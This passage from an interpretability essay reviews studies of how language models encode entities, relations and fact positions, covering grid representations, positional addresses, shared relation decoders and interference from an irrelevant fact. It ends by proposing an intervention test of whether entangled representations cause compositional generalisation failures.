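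The grid also seems to hold for unlikely pairings. In texts that state whether a nurse and a chief executive are male or female, a readout based on the grid matched the sex to the right person 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it didn't.

Dai and colleagues next fitted the directions on stories about one domain, such as cities, and applied them to another, such as jobs. The fit varied a lot between domains. It improved when they first added a translation vector, the average difference between activations in the two domains. They take this as evidence that the grid keeps its structure but shifts position between domains.

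A constant shift in position is enough to make a readout fit badly. Suppose a readout correctly places the three entities in city stories at 1, 2 and 3, but places those in job stories at 4, 5 and 6. The order and spacing are still correct, but R² for the job stories is −12.5, far worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting 3 from each of those predictions makes the fit perfect. If the shifts in real models are like this, step 2 of the entanglement argument still holds, because the representation does change with context. But the harm would be easy to repair, since a model could estimate the offset from any familiar relation in the text and apply it to all the others.

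The experiment doesn't establish that the shifts are this regular, because Dai and colleagues calculated a separate translation vector for each cell of the grid. This makes the average activation in each cell match the target domain whether or not the shifts have anything in common. If the job stories had put the entities at 6, 4 and 5, separate shifts of −5, −2 and −2 would still restore 1, 2 and 3. A single average shift of −3 would give 3, 1 and 2, which is wrong for every entity. The method also requires the experimenter to know which cell an attribute belongs to before correcting its activation.

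Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the translation vectors may contain some information about the entity and relation numbers. Random vectors and a learned matrix did worse than the translation vectors, but neither comparison tests for regularity. Using a single vector for each pair of domains, averaged over all the cells, would test for it, and the remaining error would measure the irregular part.

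Their other tests are closer to the case of the table and the house, because they change the structure of a story within one domain. One test removed some of the facts about the second and third entities, and another changed the order of those facts. Directions fitted on the altered stories predicted the numbers in the original ones with an R² of about 0.8, without any translation, and the reverse also worked. So most of the representation stayed the same when the number of facts changed.

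They also varied which entities had which relations, using 13 patterns of four to ten facts. Directions fitted on one pattern usually worked on the others, but those from the three simplest patterns did worse on the most complex ones. In the simple patterns, each relation occurs with only one entity, so the relation number determines the entity number and a readout can't learn to separate the two. The toy experiment had a similar gap in coverage.

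It is less clear what the relation number represents. Each domain seems to introduce its relations in a fixed order, so "designed in" is always relation 2. The number might therefore represent either that order or the relation's meaning, and reordering the later facts doesn't distinguish the two. Meaning has some influence, because relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar positions on the grid.

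### Addressing facts by order of mention

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that order matters a great deal once the model reads a question. The prompts list facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and then ask what one of the people eats. Zhou recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and modelled it as

h(C, q) = c(C) + a(p) + ε.

Here c(C) is an offset for the whole context C, p is the list position of the fact that question q asks about, and ε is the remainder. The vector a(p) is an address shared by all contexts, so the second fact has the same address whoever it concerns.

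With four facts, the addresses explained 66% of the variation between questions about the same list in Qwen2.5-7B, 49% in Llama 3.1 8B and 29% in Gemma 3 4B. A similar model based on the person instead of the position explained none of this variation. The variation that the addresses leave unexplained is large and could include irregular effects of particular pairings.

The addresses also affect the answer. Zhou calculated the average change in the model's state, over many lists, when the question moves from one fact to another, and added it to the state for a question about a new list. Qwen then gave the answer for the fact at the new position in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. Inserting the model's own state for the other question, which gives a rough upper limit, worked in 92–97% of cases. Once rescaled, a vector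 calculated from lists about eating worked nearly as well on lists about owning, visiting or playing as vectors calculated from those lists.

The effect of adding an unrelated fact on another fact's address depends on where the new fact goes. Zhou cut lists of eight facts down to their first two, three or more, and compared the addresses. For every fact except the last one in the shortened list, the vector from the first address to that fact's address barely changed direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99, and its length changed by at most 8%. Reading from left to right doesn't by itself explain this, because the question comes after the whole list and its state could depend on every fact.

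By contrast, an unrelated fact at the start of the list should push every later fact to the next address. Zhou didn't test this insertion directly, but reversing a list of two facts almost reversed the difference between their addresses, with cosine similarities of −0.82 to −0.93. This change in the representation is large but probably harmless, because the fact moves to an address that the later layers can already use.

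Later addresses are also closer together. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 44% of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 25% in Llama and 13% in Gemma. A simple model shows why this matters. If the remainder ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the nearest other address is a distance d away, the noise crosses the halfway point towards that neighbour with probability

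1 − Φ(d / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, this is about 2% for d = 4 and 31% for d = 1. An added fact can therefore create confusion without moving any existing address.

The steering results fit this model. In Qwen, the vectors selected the intended fact in 76% of cases with four facts, 50% with six and 34% with eight. But the rough upper limit stayed high at every length, so crowding limits Zhou's averaged vectors more than it limits Qwen itself. Qwen's own states must contain further information about which fact to use.

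More natural text seems to add irregular variation. Zhou rewrote the lists as paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts. The success rate of the same steering vectors fell from 80.5% to 44.5% in Qwen, from 52.2% to 42.4% in Gemma and from 29.3% to 14.0% in Llama. Recalculating the vectors from paragraphs didn't help, though it should have if the new format had only changed the addresses in the same way for every paragraph. The share of variation that the addresses explain also fell, for example from 71% to 45% in Qwen. The models still answered almost every question correctly, so their readouts worked despite these changes.

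Zhou also tested whether the separate changes for person and relation add up to the joint change. Each list had four facts: what Alice eats, what Alice carries, what Bob eats and what Bob carries. In Qwen, a vector for changing both person and relation selected the right fact in 68.5% of cases, while the sum of the two separate vectors did so in 43.8%. In all three models, the non-additive part was more than half as long as the joint change. Person and relation are therefore entangled by the earlier definition.

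Yet a simple code for position can produce this result. Suppose the four facts, in that order, have addresses at 0, 1, 2 and 4 on a line. Changing Alice to Bob then adds 2 to the address if the question is about eating and 3 if it is about carrying, although the state depends only on the fact's position. So whether a representation counts as entangled can depend on which factors the experimenter chooses. The measured addresses predicted the direction of the non-additive part with an average cosine similarity of 0.38 to 0.47, compared with about zero when Zhou shuffled the positions. But a cosine of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of a vector's squared length, so much of the interaction has some other source.

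The grid Dai and colleagues found looks more additive than this, perhaps because they measured different tokens and kept only the directions that best predict the entity and relation numbers. Their plots would not show a large interaction in other directions.

Another of Zhou's tests resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and the girl. After a list such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David.", the model must answer "Whom does Alice love?" or "Who loves Bob?" A sum of one vector for the fact and one for the role in question explained 58–77% of the variation, and allowing a separate vector for each combination raised this only to 65–82%. The change from one role to the other also had a similar direction for "loves", "trusts", "helps" and other relations. If these models had only separate features for each person in each role, there would be no reason to expect a shared direction.

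A good representation doesn't guarantee good answers. Zhou ran the same tests on released checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2-7B's pretraining. After 17 billion tokens, the addresses already explained 29% of the variation at the best layer, but the model chose the right answer out of four only 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

### What different relations share

A model may also not represent each relation separately to begin with. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, studied decoders of the form

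f(s) = Ws + b,

where s is the model's vector for a subject such as "Paris". The matrix W and vector b are specific to one relation. For "city in country", passing f(s) through the model's output layer should give "France".

Christ and colleagues applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation to test whether the decoders were interchangeable. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic all scored about 65% on one another's subjects. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the decoder made for them. Relations whose answer is a country formed a similar group. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. They conclude that the decoders extract general properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

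The gender results are weak evidence by themselves, because there are only two possible answers and always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time. The country results are harder to explain this way. If the conclusion is right, a new relation that asks for a familiar property should be easy. But a decoder that extracts only the property would give the same answer for the country where a person was born and the country where she lives, so it would get at least one wrong whenever the two countries differ. The decoders only approximate what the model does, and the model may distinguish the two relations in ways a linear map misses.

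Christ and colleagues also trained a network to produce a decoder from the model's vector for a relation's name. It had fewer than a million parameters but was more accurate than the 47 separate decoders it replaced, which had 788 million in total. On held-out general-knowledge relations, it worked only when training included a relation so similar that the two decoders were practically interchangeable. On held-out arithmetic relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", it reached 96%. The arithmetic relations cover their range densely and follow a simple pattern, so this result fits the earlier evidence that the variety of training data matters more than the amount.

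### An irrelevant fact in the prompt

The best behavioural evidence that irrelevant structure affects a relation's answer comes from Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but irrelevant, and it makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer ("Beijing") minus that of the irrelevant one ("Tokyo"). In 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts, covering 19 kinds of relation, the model favoured the correct answer without the extra sentence, and adding the sentence cut the margin by at least 0.5. The average cut in those prompts was 3.86, which lowers the odds of the correct answer against the irrelevant one by a factor of about 47. The model can still favour the correct answer if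 the original margin was larger than the cut.

They then searched for attention heads whose removal restores the margin. Switching off 80 of the model's 1,024 heads more than reversed the loss on average, while switching off random heads made it slightly worse. Removing the same 80 heads worked across all four families of relations. Without them, the model did as well as before on ordinary prompts, with the correct answer among its top three choices 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% originally. On artificial tasks that require learning a mapping from examples in the prompt, however, top-ten accuracy fell from 66.9% to 61.0%.

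This interference need not involve entanglement. The heads might copy "Tokyo" to the end of the prompt and leave the representation of China's capital intact. A gentler intervention hints that they do more than copy. When Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the prompt without the extra sentence, the model recovered 60% of the lost margin. The logit for the irrelevant answer fell and the logit for the correct one rose, whereas pure copying would mainly affect the irrelevant answer. But the model rescales its final state before predicting, so a strong signal for "Tokyo" could indirectly weaken the signal for "Beijing".

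### The missing intervention

Zheng and Shi's experiment comes closest to a causal test of the entanglement explanation in a pretrained model, because it removes a source of interference and then measures the model's predictions again. But it tests a familiar fact, the capital of China, rather than a new combination. Zhou's lists pair people and foods in ways that are almost certainly new, yet the models answer nearly every question correctly, so there is no failure for entanglement to explain. The steering experiments by Zhou and by Dai and colleagues show that models use certain representations, but neither study tests whether making a representation less entangled improves generalisation.

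To test whether irregular entanglement explains a pretrained model's failures, an experimenter could fine-tune the model on sentences like those in COGS, hold out some combinations, and collect the held-out sentences that it gets wrong. As in the test proposed for the bump networks, they could then replace the model's state for each of these sentences with the sum of the relation's typical state and the context's regular shift, which removes the irregular part. If this corrected the answers and random changes of the same size did not, irregular entanglement would be a good explanation of the failures. For comparison, the experimenter could also remove only the regular shift, which should help much less if the irregular part causes the failures.
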